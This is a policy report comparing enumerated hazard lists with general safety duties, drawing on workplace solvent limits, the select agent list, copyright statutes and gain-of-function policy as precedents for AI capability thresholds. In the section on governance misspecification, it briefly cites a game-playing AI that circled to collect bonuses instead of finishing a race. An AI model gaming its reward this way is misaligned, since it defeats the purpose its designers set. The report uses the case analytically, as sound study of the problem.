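# Enumerated hazard lists and general safety duties as precedents for AI capability thresholds

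## Named hazards and general duties

Safety law can set controls for specific hazards named in advance, or it can oblige whoever creates a danger to keep people safe from it. An *enumerated list* is a rule that covers only the hazards, items or controls it names in advance, such as a list of goods that companies may not export without a licence. A *general safety duty* is a legal obligation to keep people safe from hazards that the law does not name one by one. US employers have such a duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970.

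The companies that build the most capable AI models, and the lawmakers who have begun to regulate them, rely mostly on short lists of abilities that would make a model dangerous. Lists and general duties have both been used for much longer in factories, laboratories, power stations and oil platforms, where dangers have sometimes appeared that the rules did not cover.

### One solvent, two rules

Factories use the solvent 1-bromopropane to degrease metal and electronics and to spray adhesives, and some dry cleaners use it too. *1-Bromopropane* is a hazard alert from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does the research. It links the solvent to nerve damage in workers and, based on animal studies, to possible cancer and reproductive harm. It also describes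 a 2007 clinical report on six workers who glued foam cushions with a spray containing the solvent. The air they breathed averaged 108 parts per million (ppm) of the solvent over seven hours. All six had pain or numbness in their legs, and five had difficulty walking. Two years later, the two worst affected still had trouble walking.

California's permissible exposure limit for this solvent, according to the alert, is 5 ppm averaged over the working day. To check a plant, an inspector samples the air near a worker, multiplies each concentration by the hours the worker spent in it, adds the products and divides by eight. A worker who spends seven hours at 108 ppm and one hour in clean air has an average exposure of 94.5 ppm, almost nineteen times the limit. The inspector does not have to show that 94.5 ppm harms anybody, because the state settled that question when it set the limit.

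Federal OSHA has no limit for the solvent. Where it enforces the law directly, an inspector must fall back on the Act's general duty clause, under which employers must keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A recognized hazard is one that the employer or its industry already knows to be a hazard. Kimberly Stille, then acting head of OSHA's enforcement programmes, set out what this takes in a memorandum to regional offices. According to Stille (2018), in *Enforcement Policy for Respiratory Hazards Not Covered by OSHA Permissible Exposure Limits*, the agency has to prove four things:

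- the employer left its own workers exposed to a hazard;
- the employer or the industry recognized the hazard;
- it was killing or seriously harming people, or was likely to;
- the employer had a workable and effective way to correct it.

Professional bodies publish recommended limits for many chemicals, but the memorandum warns inspectors not to base a case solely on an air sample that exceeds one of them, since a recommended limit may be far below the level at which people fall seriously ill. Inspectors will usually need an expert or a peer-reviewed study to show that the measured level could do serious harm. No worker has to be ill already, though an ill worker is the strongest evidence. Diseases that take many years to develop, such as cancer, are especially hard to prove. If any of the four elements is missing, the local office sends a letter of advice instead of a citation. In the memorandum's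 sample letter, which concerns 1-bromopropane, the office asks the employer to act "voluntarily".

The general duty covers a solvent that the federal list leaves out, but it is easiest to enforce after someone has been hurt. The cushion plant, with six patients in a clinic, would have made a comparatively strong case. A plant at 20 ppm whose workers feel well would probably make a weak one, even though 20 ppm is four times California's limit.

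Numerical limits become outdated. When OSHA and NIOSH wrote their alert, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional body, recommended a limit of 10 ppm for the solvent. Stille's sample letter records that ACGIH lowered this to 0.1 ppm in 2014. A plant at 4 ppm would meet California's limit but be at 40 times ACGIH's new one. Limits also differ for another solvent, 1,2-dichloroethane. The industrial hygienists' association AIHA (2026) gives NIOSH's recommended limit as 1 ppm and ACGIH's as 10 ppm, and reports that OSHA itself acknowledges that many of its binding limits are outdated and inadequate.

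The lawyer Gabrielle Sigel points out that OSHA's regulations treat an employer who complies with a specific standard as having complied with the law on that point (Sigel (2018), in *New OSHA Enforcement Policy Under General Duty Clause for Worksite Exposure to Air Contaminants*). An outdated limit can therefore do harm, because it can displace the general duty for the hazard it names.

### Naming the hazard and prescribing the means

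Whether a law names a hazard is separate from whether it prescribes the means of control, so lists are not always rigid or duties always flexible. Peter Wilkinson, an official in Australia's offshore safety section, complained that people use "prescription", "goal setting" and "self regulation" as if everybody agreed on what they meant (Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*). Here, *goal-based regulation* means regulation that sets the result to be reached and leaves the means to the company. Wilkinson traces its modern British form to Lord Robens's inquiry into health and safety at work, which reported in 1972 and held that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them.

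A goal-based rule may name its hazard or not, and so may a rule that dictates the means. All four combinations exist.

| | The law prescribes the means | The law leaves the means to the company |
|---|---|---|
| **The law names the hazard** | Britain's Power Press Regulations 1965 | California's limit for 1-bromopropane |
| **The law does not name the hazard** | OSHA's Hazard Communication standard | The US general duty clause |

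The British regulations covered only power presses and required a specific procedure. After anyone had set the tools on a press, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. California's limit also applies to a specific substance, but it sets a maximum concentration in the air and leaves the employer largely free to choose how to meet it, such as by switching to a water-based glue, enclosing the spray booth or improving the ventilation. OSHA's Hazard Communication standard applies to hazardous chemicals as a class, including those with no exposure limit, but it requires specific actions. Employers must make safety data sheets available and train workers in the hazards and in the use of protective equipment. The general duty clause doesn't specify a chemical or a remedy.

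Real rules do not always fit in one cell. Wilkinson's example of goal setting, from the Factories Act 1961, required employers to fence securely "every dangerous part of machinery". The rule specifies a kind of hazard and a kind of control, but not which parts are dangerous or how to fence them. Safety cases, the written arguments by which operators of hazardous plants show that their controls are good enough, are hard to classify for a different reason. The operator chooses the controls, but they become binding once the regulator accepts them.

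For hazards that nobody planned for, whether a rule lists specific hazards matters more than whether it prescribes how to control them. A rule that lists hazards but leaves the controls open lets a company adopt a better extractor fan when one comes on the market, but it doesn't protect workers exposed to a solvent that isn't on the list. A company may switch to such a solvent specifically to avoid a listed one. OSHA and NIOSH recommend substitution as one of the most effective controls, but they add that the replacement may have hazards of its own.

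How well a regime works depends on more than whether it uses a list or a general duty. Wilkinson writes that people widely credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, but he doubts that anyone had done the research to isolate the cause, and he believes the rules would have achieved less without active inspectors. The same caution applies to any comparison of lists with duties, since either may outperform the other mainly because it is better enforced rather than better drafted.

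### Unforeseen hazards and the time to control them

"Unforeseen" covers situations that call for different remedies. A hazard may be known to nobody, as when a solvent damages nerves but no patient or animal study has yet shown it. It may be known to somebody but left out of the rule, which is where 1-bromopropane stands in relation to OSHA's exposure limits. Or a listed danger may arrive by an unlisted route, as when a rule limits a solvent in the air and workers absorb it through the skin. (California attached a warning about skin contact to its limit for this reason; 1-bromopropane passes readily through skin and through most glove materials.)

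These differences affect how much a rule is at fault for a gap. Drafters cannot list a hazard nobody knows about, so a gap of this kind is an argument for research and for prompt reporting of new findings. Leaving out a known hazard suggests that the people responsible for adding entries were slow or unwilling to act. An unlisted route is usually a drafting fault, because the rule described the expected path to the harm instead of the harm itself. Every hazard is unknown at first, but it becomes a known omission if nobody updates the list after the evidence is out.

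*Time to control* is the time from the first public evidence of a hazard to the first binding control on it. This measure and the three-way sorting are this report's own tools for comparing the regimes, not legal terms. Advice is not binding, so the OSHA and NIOSH alert, which disclaims any new legal obligation, does not count. Nor do rules that apply to every hazardous chemical alike. A general duty counts from the day an authority first enforces it against the hazard in question, not from the day it became law. This somewhat understates how quickly general duties can work, since a careful employer may act on one years before any enforcement, and such cases are seldom publicly recorded.

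California took about two years to set a limit specific to 1-bromopropane, counting from the clinical report of 2007 to the state documents of 2009 to which the alert traces the limit. The federal government has taken far longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates chemicals under a separate statute, took on the work. EPA's *Risk Evaluation for 1-Bromopropane (1-BP)* dates the start of the agency's assessment to December 2016 and its publication to August 2020. A revised finding followed in December 2022 and a proposed rule in the summer of 2024. EPA's *Risk Management for 1-Bromopropane (1-BP)* describes the proposal, which includes a limit on the concentration workers may inhale and a workplace protection programme. In July 2026, nineteen years after the clinical report and nearly ten after EPA began its assessment, the final rule was still in preparation, with publication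 intended for that August, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *EPA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings*.

The delay may arise partly because a listing requires a broad decision. According to Stille's memorandum, inspectors are unlikely to establish a hazard where the exposed employees wore suitable respirators under a sound programme. EPA's revised finding makes no such allowance. The *Final Risk Evaluation for 1-Bromopropane (1-BP)* does not assume that workers always have protective equipment or wear it properly. An inspector judges one workplace on the day of the visit, whereas EPA's finding has to hold wherever people use the solvent.

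However, 2007 is probably too late a starting date, so the true intervals are probably longer. California based its limit on reproductive and developmental harm in animals, and NIOSH had published measurements of up to 254 ppm among cushion workers by 2003. Measuring from a disaster would make regulators look even faster, because it leaves out whatever anybody knew beforehand. Wilkinson records, for example, that Britain amended its rules on major industrial hazards in 1987, after the Bhopal gas disaster, and in 1988, after the Sandoz warehouse fire of 1986.

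### Capability thresholds as a list

An AI *capability threshold* is a named level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer promises, or is legally required, to apply stated safeguards. The developer tests the model for that ability, and a result at or above the threshold triggers the safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or restrictions on its use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, most often for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. These thresholds form an enumerated list because only the abilities they name trigger safeguards. An unlisted ability can be just as dangerous and trigger none, much as 1-bromopropane at 108 ppm breaches no federal exposure limit.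 Google DeepMind derives its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Legislation has so far taken the same approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories set measurable tiers of capability for each systemic risk they have identified. Unlisted dangers have had only a few years to test these arrangements, compared with decades in the regulation of pathogens, exports, reactors and workplaces.

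## The case for and against specifying hazards in advance

Lawyers would call California's exposure limit a rule and the federal general duty clause a standard. A *rule* sets out, before anyone acts, what the law requires, such as a limit of 5 ppm averaged over the working day. A *standard* states an aim, such as a workplace free from recognized hazards, and an inspector or judge decides afterwards what it required in a particular case. An enumerated list is a rule about which hazards count, and a general safety duty is a standard. Lawyers and economists have debated the choice between them for half a century, and much of the debate is about cost.

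### The price of being specific

Ehrlich and Posner (1974) argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* that making a law more precise costs money at the start, in research and in negotiating the wording, but saves money later because people can tell what the law requires and have less to dispute. On this view, a lawmaker should keep adding detail as long as each addition saves more than it costs.

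The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treats the choice between the two as a question of when to work out what safe conduct requires. He argues that a rule usually costs more to create, while a standard costs more for people to interpret when they decide how to act and for courts to apply afterwards. Lawmakers do the work once for a rule, but companies and courts repeat it under a standard each time the question comes up, so a rule is better suited to conduct that is frequent and much the same everywhere.

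Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agency spends $2 million on studies and hearings to set a limit for a solvent. Proving that a plant broke the limit costs $2,000, while proving a breach of a general duty costs $40,000, mostly for experts. The limit saves $38,000 a case, so it pays for itself at the 53rd case. The agency will easily reach that number if thousands of factories use the solvent in the same way, but not if only three specialised plants use it. If plants differ so much that the agency needs several limits, the savings from each one have to cover its own cost.

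This reasoning applies poorly to new hazards. Nobody can study a hazard before knowing it exists, and money spent on a predicted hazard is wasted if it never arises. The economics seem to favour starting with a general duty and adding a specific rule once similar cases recur. Jonas Schuett and co-authors have recommended a similar move from principles to rules for AI.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be elaborate, and a court applying a standard may look at only one or two facts. People who find a standard subtler than a rule may be comparing a detailed standard with a crude rule.

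### Three ways to retire a pilot

The law professor Colin Diver asked when the law should stop an airline pilot from flying. In principle a pilot should retire when the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, tried to put this into words in three ways:

- nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning sixty;
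- nobody may fly one who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident;
- nobody may fly one who falls into a disqualifying category in a set of tables covering experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other variables.

He judged them on three qualities. A rule is *transparent* if its words have a settled meaning for the people who must follow it, *accessible* if they can apply it without much effort, and *congruent* if its results fit its purpose. The age limit is transparent and accessible but fits its purpose badly. The "unreasonable risk" version seems to fit, but two examiners may read it quite differently. The tables are objective and might fit well, but they are laborious to use.

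Exceptions don't solve the problem. If the law lets unusually healthy sixty-year-olds keep flying, somebody has to define "unusually healthy" and so faces the same choice again. Listing the things an examiner should consider, such as age, alertness and skill, doesn't help much either unless the law also sets the weight of each.

The age limit is *over-inclusive* because it grounds pilots who are still safe, and *under-inclusive* because it lets some dangerous fifty-year-old pilots keep flying. A list of hazards can fail in the same two ways, by restricting something harmless or omitting something dangerous. Diver warns that vague rules have this problem too, since people misread them. Making a rule clearer may only replace mistakes in applying it with mistakes in writing it. Mistakes in writing last until somebody amends the rule, and Diver points out that amendment is costly and that society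 bears losses in the meantime. For a hazard missing from a list, those losses are the harm done during the time to control.

Diver's analysis also suggests why different bodies write different kinds of law. Legislatures tend to write open wording because many members with different values have to agree on it. Agencies with many scattered inspectors, among which he names OSHA, tend to write very clear rules because supervising each inspector's judgement is expensive. The American arrangement, in which Congress wrote the general duty and OSHA enforces numerical limits, fits this pattern. Diver based the article partly on a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. The Conference generally favours precise rules, but Diver called generalizations about the best degree of precision "inherently suspect".

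### A copying law and the MP3 player

Most rules refer to something easier to identify than what the lawmaker cares about. A rule that bars pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday, for example, uses age as a proxy for declining fitness to fly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy unsuccessfully. The idea comes from AI research, where designers often reward a system for something easy to measure instead of what they want. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race.

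The paper's clearest legal example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies claimed that copying music at home was illegal, which makers of recording equipment disputed. Congress settled the dispute by allowing the copying and adding a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. It also wanted to stop people from making digital copies of digital copies.

Congress expected digital tape recorders to become ordinary household appliances and wrote the Act's definitions around them. The Act applied to a "digital audio recording device", which had to be able to copy a "digital musical recording". The second term excluded recordings stored on any object that also held computer programs, such as a computer hard drive.

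Digital tape never caught on with households. When the record industry's trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court applied the definitions as written. The Rio copied files only from a computer's hard drive, and those files were not digital musical recordings under the definitions. The Rio therefore could not copy such recordings and was not a digital audio recording device. The judges kept to the wording even though they saw that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could escape it by passing music through a computer.

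In hazard terms, the law listed the danger, but its drafters had expressly excluded the way it came about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests that a looser definition might have covered the Rio and later the iPod, but might also have imposed a royalty on ordinary computers. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it defined self-driving cars so broadly that the definition included vehicles with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write a new one to avoid effectively banning most new models.

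Congress used much broader words in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits distributing any "technology, product, service, device" or component designed primarily to break the encryption on copyrighted works. One of the Act's architects said that the drafters were aiming at "black boxes", physical gadgets like those that people used to unscramble cable television. Those gadgets never appeared. Pirates shared free software instead, and courts applied the ban to the software and even to web links that led to it. The paper treats this as another failure, because Congress banned more than it meant to and brought the law into tension with the constitutional protection of speech, which earlier courts had extended to computer code. But the Act handled an unforeseen hazard better than that verdict implies, because it still applied when piracy took a form that nobody in Congress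 had expected.

These cases show how rules can fail to serve their purposes, but not how often this happens, because they were chosen as examples of failure. The paper also does not compare how common the problem is in emerging technologies with how common it is elsewhere.

### Who may fill the gap

The court in the Rio case saw the gap and declined to fill it. Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu focused on this problem in *Incomplete Law* (2003), arguing that no legislature can specify every harmful act in advance, so all law is incomplete, and what matters is who has the power to extend it to new cases.

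Courts can extend vague law, but they have to wait until somebody brings a case, usually after harm has occurred. Regulators can investigate, write new rules and stop an activity before anybody sues. Pistor and Xu thought this power was justified when the expected harm is large and the regulator can describe the dangerous conduct in reasonably standard terms. A regulator that can't describe the conduct this way may stop harmless activities or miss harmful ones.

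A short list of hazards may work well if an agency can add to it within weeks, while a broad duty may do little if nobody can enforce it before an injury. In the United States, agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it, and wait thirty days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes faster routes, including rules that take effect immediately and go out for comment later, but warns that many of them are narrow or open to legal challenge.

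### A worked comparison

A simple sum shows what the delays are worth:

**expected uncontrolled harm = new hazards per year × years to control × harm per hazard per year**

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose people discover two new hazards each year, and each hazard injures ten people a year until somebody controls it.

Under a list, the government adds every known hazard once every four years. A newly discovered hazard stays off the list for up to four years, depending on how soon the next amendment comes, so the average delay is two years. The expected harm is 2 × 2 × 10, or 40 injuries a year.

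Under a general duty, companies recognize some share *p* of the new hazards and control them at once. The others wait five years, until enough people are ill for an inspector to prove a case. The expected harm is 2 × (1 − *p*) × 5 × 10, or 100 × (1 − *p*) injuries a year. (The sum gives companies credit for acting before any enforcement, which time to control as defined earlier does not. Without that credit the duty would lose its main advantage.)

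The duty does better when 100 × (1 − *p*) is less than 40, that is, when companies recognize more than 60% of new hazards unprompted. The number of hazards and the harm each one does appear on both sides and cancel out. In general, the share that companies recognize must exceed 1 − (average wait under the list ÷ wait for hazards that companies miss).

| Invented case | Average wait under the list | Wait for hazards companies miss | Share companies must recognize |
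|---|---|---|---|
| List amended every four years | 2 years | 5 years | more than 60% |
| List amended every two years | 1 year | 5 years | more than 80% |
| Four-year cycle, plus two years to draft each amendment | 4 years | 5 years | more than 20% |
| Four-year cycle, but cases under the duty take longer to prove | 2 years | 10 years | more than 80% |

If adding a hazard to the list takes longer than applying the general duty to a hazard that companies missed, the duty works faster even when companies recognize no hazards themselves. The federal effort to regulate 1-bromopropane had produced no final rule after nineteen years, and almost any enforced duty would work faster than a list that slow.

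Counting hazards equally makes the duty look more effective than it is if companies overlook the worst ones. Suppose they recognize six hazards in ten, but these injure only six people a year each, while the four they miss injure sixteen each. The average is still ten injuries per hazard, but the missed hazards account for 64% of the harm, and 64 people a year are injured under the duty, compared with 40 under the list. This is a realistic worry because cancers and other slow-developing diseases are both severe and hard to trace to a workplace.

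The calculation also leaves out enforcement. It assumes that everyone obeys a new entry on the list from the first day, and that the first successful case under the general duty brings every company into line. The second assumption is weaker, because a citation, unlike a limit, binds only one employer. The calculation omits what companies spend on precautions, including those against dangers that turn out to be imaginary, and the harm of punishing a company that had no fair notice of what the law required.

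A government can also have both a list and a general duty. Using the same invented figures, if companies recognized 60% of hazards immediately, the remaining 40% would be added to the list after an average of two years. The expected harm would fall to 2 × 0.4 × 2 × 10, or 16 injuries a year, against 40 under either arrangement alone. This holds only if the list does not weaken the duty, as it can in US workplace law when complying with an outdated limit counts as complying with the law.

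### Box-ticking, evasion and self-judgement

Critics of lists say they encourage box-ticking. A company that has dealt with every listed hazard has little legal reason to look for others, and a regulator may come to treat the list as the goal. Reviews are the obvious remedy, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that US agencies often treat reviews of their own rules as box-ticking too, so a requirement to amend the list every four years may change little in practice.

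Evasion is more serious because it creates new hazards. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union planned missiles that would enter an orbital path and come down on their target before completing a circuit, so that they were never technically "in orbit". The missiles could also avoid the American early-warning system. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban that named such missiles until 1979. Companies respond to precise limits similarly, as when Nvidia modified its AI chips to comply with US export controls. In the worked comparison, such evasion would raise the number of new hazards under the list, and the two sides would no longer cancel out.

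There is still a strong case for clear limits where violations are easy to hide. Diver gives the example of unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. A clear rule makes evasion riskier and disputes shorter, whereas under a vague duty a haulier can still contest the violation after an inspector has caught him.

Critics of general duties complain that companies learn what the law required only after they have broken it. This is partly because the meaning of a new duty has not yet been settled. Diver observes that if everybody in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than sixty", the vague rule would be as transparent as an explicit age limit. Guidance and decided cases can settle a duty's meaning in this way, but only for hazards that have come up before, so companies still have to guess what the duty requires for new ones.

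A company under a general duty also has to judge its own case. Kaplow assumed that everybody knows what precautions cost. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, dropped that assumption and found that standards leave room for strategic behaviour that rules avoid. For instance, a company that exaggerates the cost of a fix may persuade a regulator that leaving the hazard alone was reasonable. Even without dishonesty, self-serving bias may lead managers to believe that their existing precautions are adequate, and hindsight bias may lead a judge who knows about the injury to believe that anybody could have foreseen it. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, considers how both biases bear on the choice between rules and standards.

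How much this matters depends on who is likely to learn of a new hazard first and what they gain by acting. A company usually knows its own process better than any agency does. It has reason to deal promptly with a danger to its own staff and plant, but it may not act on what it knows if the danger falls on strangers or appears only after twenty years. In those cases, the share of hazards that companies act on may be well below 60%.

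### Whether general law is enough

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to existing law. He describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that the resulting statutes rest on guesses about where a technology is going, that large companies shape them to their own advantage, and that agencies then find them too troublesome to update. In his view, the law of negligence, contract and fraud avoids these problems because it was not written for any particular technology. He doesn't rule out new law, but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

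The digital tape recorder example supports his argument, since Congress wrote a detailed statute for a machine that households did not buy. His case study of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the argument less well. The Act is specific to computers, but its wording is imprecise. Its ban on unauthorized access, read literally, makes it a crime to break a website's terms of service, and prosecutors brought such cases before courts interpreted the ban more narrowly. The law failed because it was too broad, and general principles can fail in the same way.

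Timing is a larger difficulty. Posner, by then a federal judge, contrasted regulators, who act before harm and mostly through rules, with courts, which act after it and mostly through standards. The law Dickinson defends is applied largely by courts. It can deter a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes, but as Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), that deterrent weakens when the damage would exceed the company's assets or when victims are unlikely to sue. Two of Dickinson's three historical chapters concern printing and magazines, where waiting to see whether the fears were justified did little harm, but waiting is more harmful when the product damages nerves, as the cushion workers' glue did.

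Dickinson's argument for generality therefore applies to a general safety duty better than his argument for restraint does. A statutory duty can be as general as the law of negligence, and it can let an inspector intervene before anybody is hurt. Dickinson might well object that such a duty gives officials another power to use selectively, a danger he stresses elsewhere in the article. But if the harm is severe and hard to reverse, leaving it to the courts means accepting that people will be injured before the courts establish what the law requires.

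## The select agent list of pathogens and toxins

The United States regulates the most dangerous pathogens with an enumerated list. A *select agent* is a bacterium, virus, fungus or toxin that the government has listed because it could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. Anyone who wants to keep a listed agent must register and accept inspections.

### What follows from a name on the list

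Congress built the system in two steps, each after an incident. According to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), an alleged white supremacist illegally obtained three vials of inactivated plague bacteria in 1995. Prosecutors charged him with mail fraud because possessing the bacteria was not a crime. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 directed the health secretary to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer between laboratories. In October 2001 somebody sent anthrax through the US mail, killing five people. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then extended the controls on listed agents to cover possession and use as well as transfer.

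The 2002 Act requires the health secretary, when deciding which agents and toxins to list, to consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, how it reaches people, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. The secretary may also consider any other criterion, including the needs of children, and must consult scientists and other departments. The agriculture secretary keeps a list for threats to animals and plants. Both secretaries must review their lists at least every two years.

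A laboratory registers for each agent separately, with either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the agriculture department's inspection service. The FBI vets everyone who will have access and repeats the check every five years. The law excludes, among others, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison and unlawful drug users. The laboratory must write security, biosafety and emergency plans, and keep records for three years. It may transfer the agent only to another registered laboratory. Violators face fines and up to ten years in prison. As with California's solvent limit, these rules apply without an inspector having to prove that a particular laboratory is dangerous.

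*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study of the select agent programme, reports that the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered. The rules also restrict certain experiments with listed agents. From 2014 to 2021, laboratories submitted 113 requests for experiments that might fall under the restrictions. Twenty did, and the programme refused eight. These figures show that officials use their powers, but not how many accidents or thefts the programme prevented.

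### Nine years for SARS, weeks for 1918 influenza

The time to control has varied enormously from one pathogen to another.

| Hazard | First public evidence | Listed | Time to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS virus | Outbreak of 2003 | 2012 | About nine years |
| Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | Announcement in October 2005 | October 2005 | Weeks |
| Hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses | No earlier than January 2020 | November 2021 | Under two years |
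| Synthesized horsepox virus | Paper published in 2018 | Not listed when synthesized | No listing to measure |

The nine-year delay in listing the SARS virus was at least partly deliberate. Listing a virus makes it harder to study, and during an outbreak many laboratories need it to develop tests and treatments. The National Research Council says officials left the SARS virus off the list in early 2004 for this reason, and it credits open international collaboration with containing the epidemic. The epidemic had ended by mid-2003, so the 2004 decision cannot have helped contain it, though the absence of restrictions during the outbreak may have. This reasoning also does not explain why the virus stayed off the list for another eight years.

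The select agent rules burden research, but nobody has measured their overall effect well. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades. They also cite a literature review that found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had held back science.

Few laboratories had reason to hold the 1918 virus, so listing it burdened few of them. CDC scientists had also helped to reconstruct it, so the regulator knew about it before the public did. Even so, the government could have listed a reconstructed virus before one existed, because the deadliness of the 1918 pandemic was well known. It came closer to doing that with the coronavirus hybrids, which it listed without waiting for one to cause an outbreak, though that entry covers only combinations of two named viruses.

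Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which is a select agent. When a Canadian team synthesized horsepox, critics worried mainly that smallpox could be synthesized too. A list of organisms addresses this concern poorly because part of the hazard was the knowledge the work produced. The team was also outside the reach of US law, so a longer US list would not have stopped it.

### Why the 2010 committee kept the list

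In 2006 a federal advisory board proposed a study of whether regulators could replace the list of names with a rule covering any organism predicted to be dangerous from its genetic sequence. Such a system could cover pathogens that nobody had seen before. The National Institutes of Health asked the National Research Council to examine the idea, and the council's committee concluded in 2010 that it was not feasible.

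Part of the problem was that a genome doesn't show everything that makes an organism a select agent. The National Research Council points out that this is a policy designation, which can depend on public fear, economic damage or secret intelligence.

Predicting the biology was harder still. The committee thought the behaviour of a single protein would be easiest to predict, followed by a group of proteins working together, a whole organism in a controlled environment, and finally two or more organisms interacting in nature. Predicting whether a microbe will cause disease and spread is a problem of the last kind, because the answer depends on the host and the surroundings as well as the microbe. The committee expected that anyone who could make such predictions reliably would probably also have cured the common cold. It thought reliable prediction might take decades, or more than a century,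 to achieve, and that until then the only reliable guide to an agent's danger would be experience with it. AI systems have since become good at predicting protein structures, but that is at the easy end of the committee's scale.

The committee advised against a research programme devoted to predicting which organisms should be select agents. A law that can send people to prison needs more certainty than a forecast provides, and the committee feared that a method for predicting dangerous properties would also help someone design them.

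The committee considered *classification* feasible. Classification means deciding whether a sequence belongs to a group that scientists already know, whereas *prediction* means working out what an unfamiliar sequence would do. Classification would make clear where each existing entry on the list ends, though it would not extend the list to unknown hazards. The list relies on species names, and the boundaries between microbial species are often unclear. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite thirteen documented cases by 2016 in which such ambiguities led to the destruction of microbial collections.

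The committee described a "yellow flag" system for sequences that looked worrying but did not amount to a select agent. Scientists would record these sequences in a central database, with evidence of what each one does. Companies that make DNA to order could check orders against the database and contact the customer about any match. Expert groups would review the evidence and decide whether to clear the sequence, study it further or consider listing it. A flag would restrict nobody, so officials could add or remove one quickly. The National Research Council offered the system for consideration but did not recommend it, because the committee had not examined its costs or its effects on research and national security.

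A yellow flag would be non-binding, but it might shorten the wait for a binding control by starting evidence collection before the formal review. It would also let officials act on a suspicion without treating it as a legal finding.

The committee called the select agent rules "appropriately backwards-looking". The rules are meant to keep known dangerous agents away from people who would misuse them by tracking who holds each stock, which works only for agents that somebody can name. If a new agent proved extraordinarily dangerous, the government could add it to the list. The committee admitted that this might seem too late, but thought a new pathogen was far more likely to emerge from nature or by accident in legitimate research than to be designed by a terrorist.

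This is a good defence of the list as a barrier to theft and misuse, but a weaker one of the list as an answer to new hazards in general. SARS emerged from nature, as the committee expected new pathogens to do, and still took nine years to reach the list. The committee relied on ordinary biosafety practice to handle such cases in the meantime, and much of that practice is based on guidance. It also found the list poorly maintained. Laboratories could not always tell why an agent was on it, and some agents seemed to be there mainly because somebody had once tested them as weapons. The list had more than 80 entries of very different risk, which drew attention away from the most dangerous ones. An executive order in July 2010 directed the departments to sort the entries into tiers and consider removing some.

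### Regulating the experiment

Another approach is to classify experiments by what they are expected to do, whatever organism they use. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, by the virologist Wain-Hobson, traces most of the current US categories to the Fink report of 2004, an early study of how others might misuse biological research. For years the government used such categories alongside lists of agents. Its 2012 policy on *dual-use research of concern*, legitimate research that could be used to cause harm, covered seven kinds of experiment, but only when they involved one of fifteen agents or toxins. A May 2024 policy combined and widened the earlier rules, including those for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and gave institutions a year to prepare.

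At the end of that year, in May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger harmful properties, and ordered a new policy. In the replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) describes "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

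The new policy still contains a list, but of seven outcomes instead of organisms, including making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". One such consequence is an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system can no longer function properly. If an experiment only might produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent body must review it before any agency funds it.

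Researchers have to judge their own work, which makes the policy resemble a general duty. They must assess each project before applying for funding and keep assessing it afterwards. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report this, they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson supports the policy and welcomes the review of borderline cases, since lists cannot cover everything that biology may produce.

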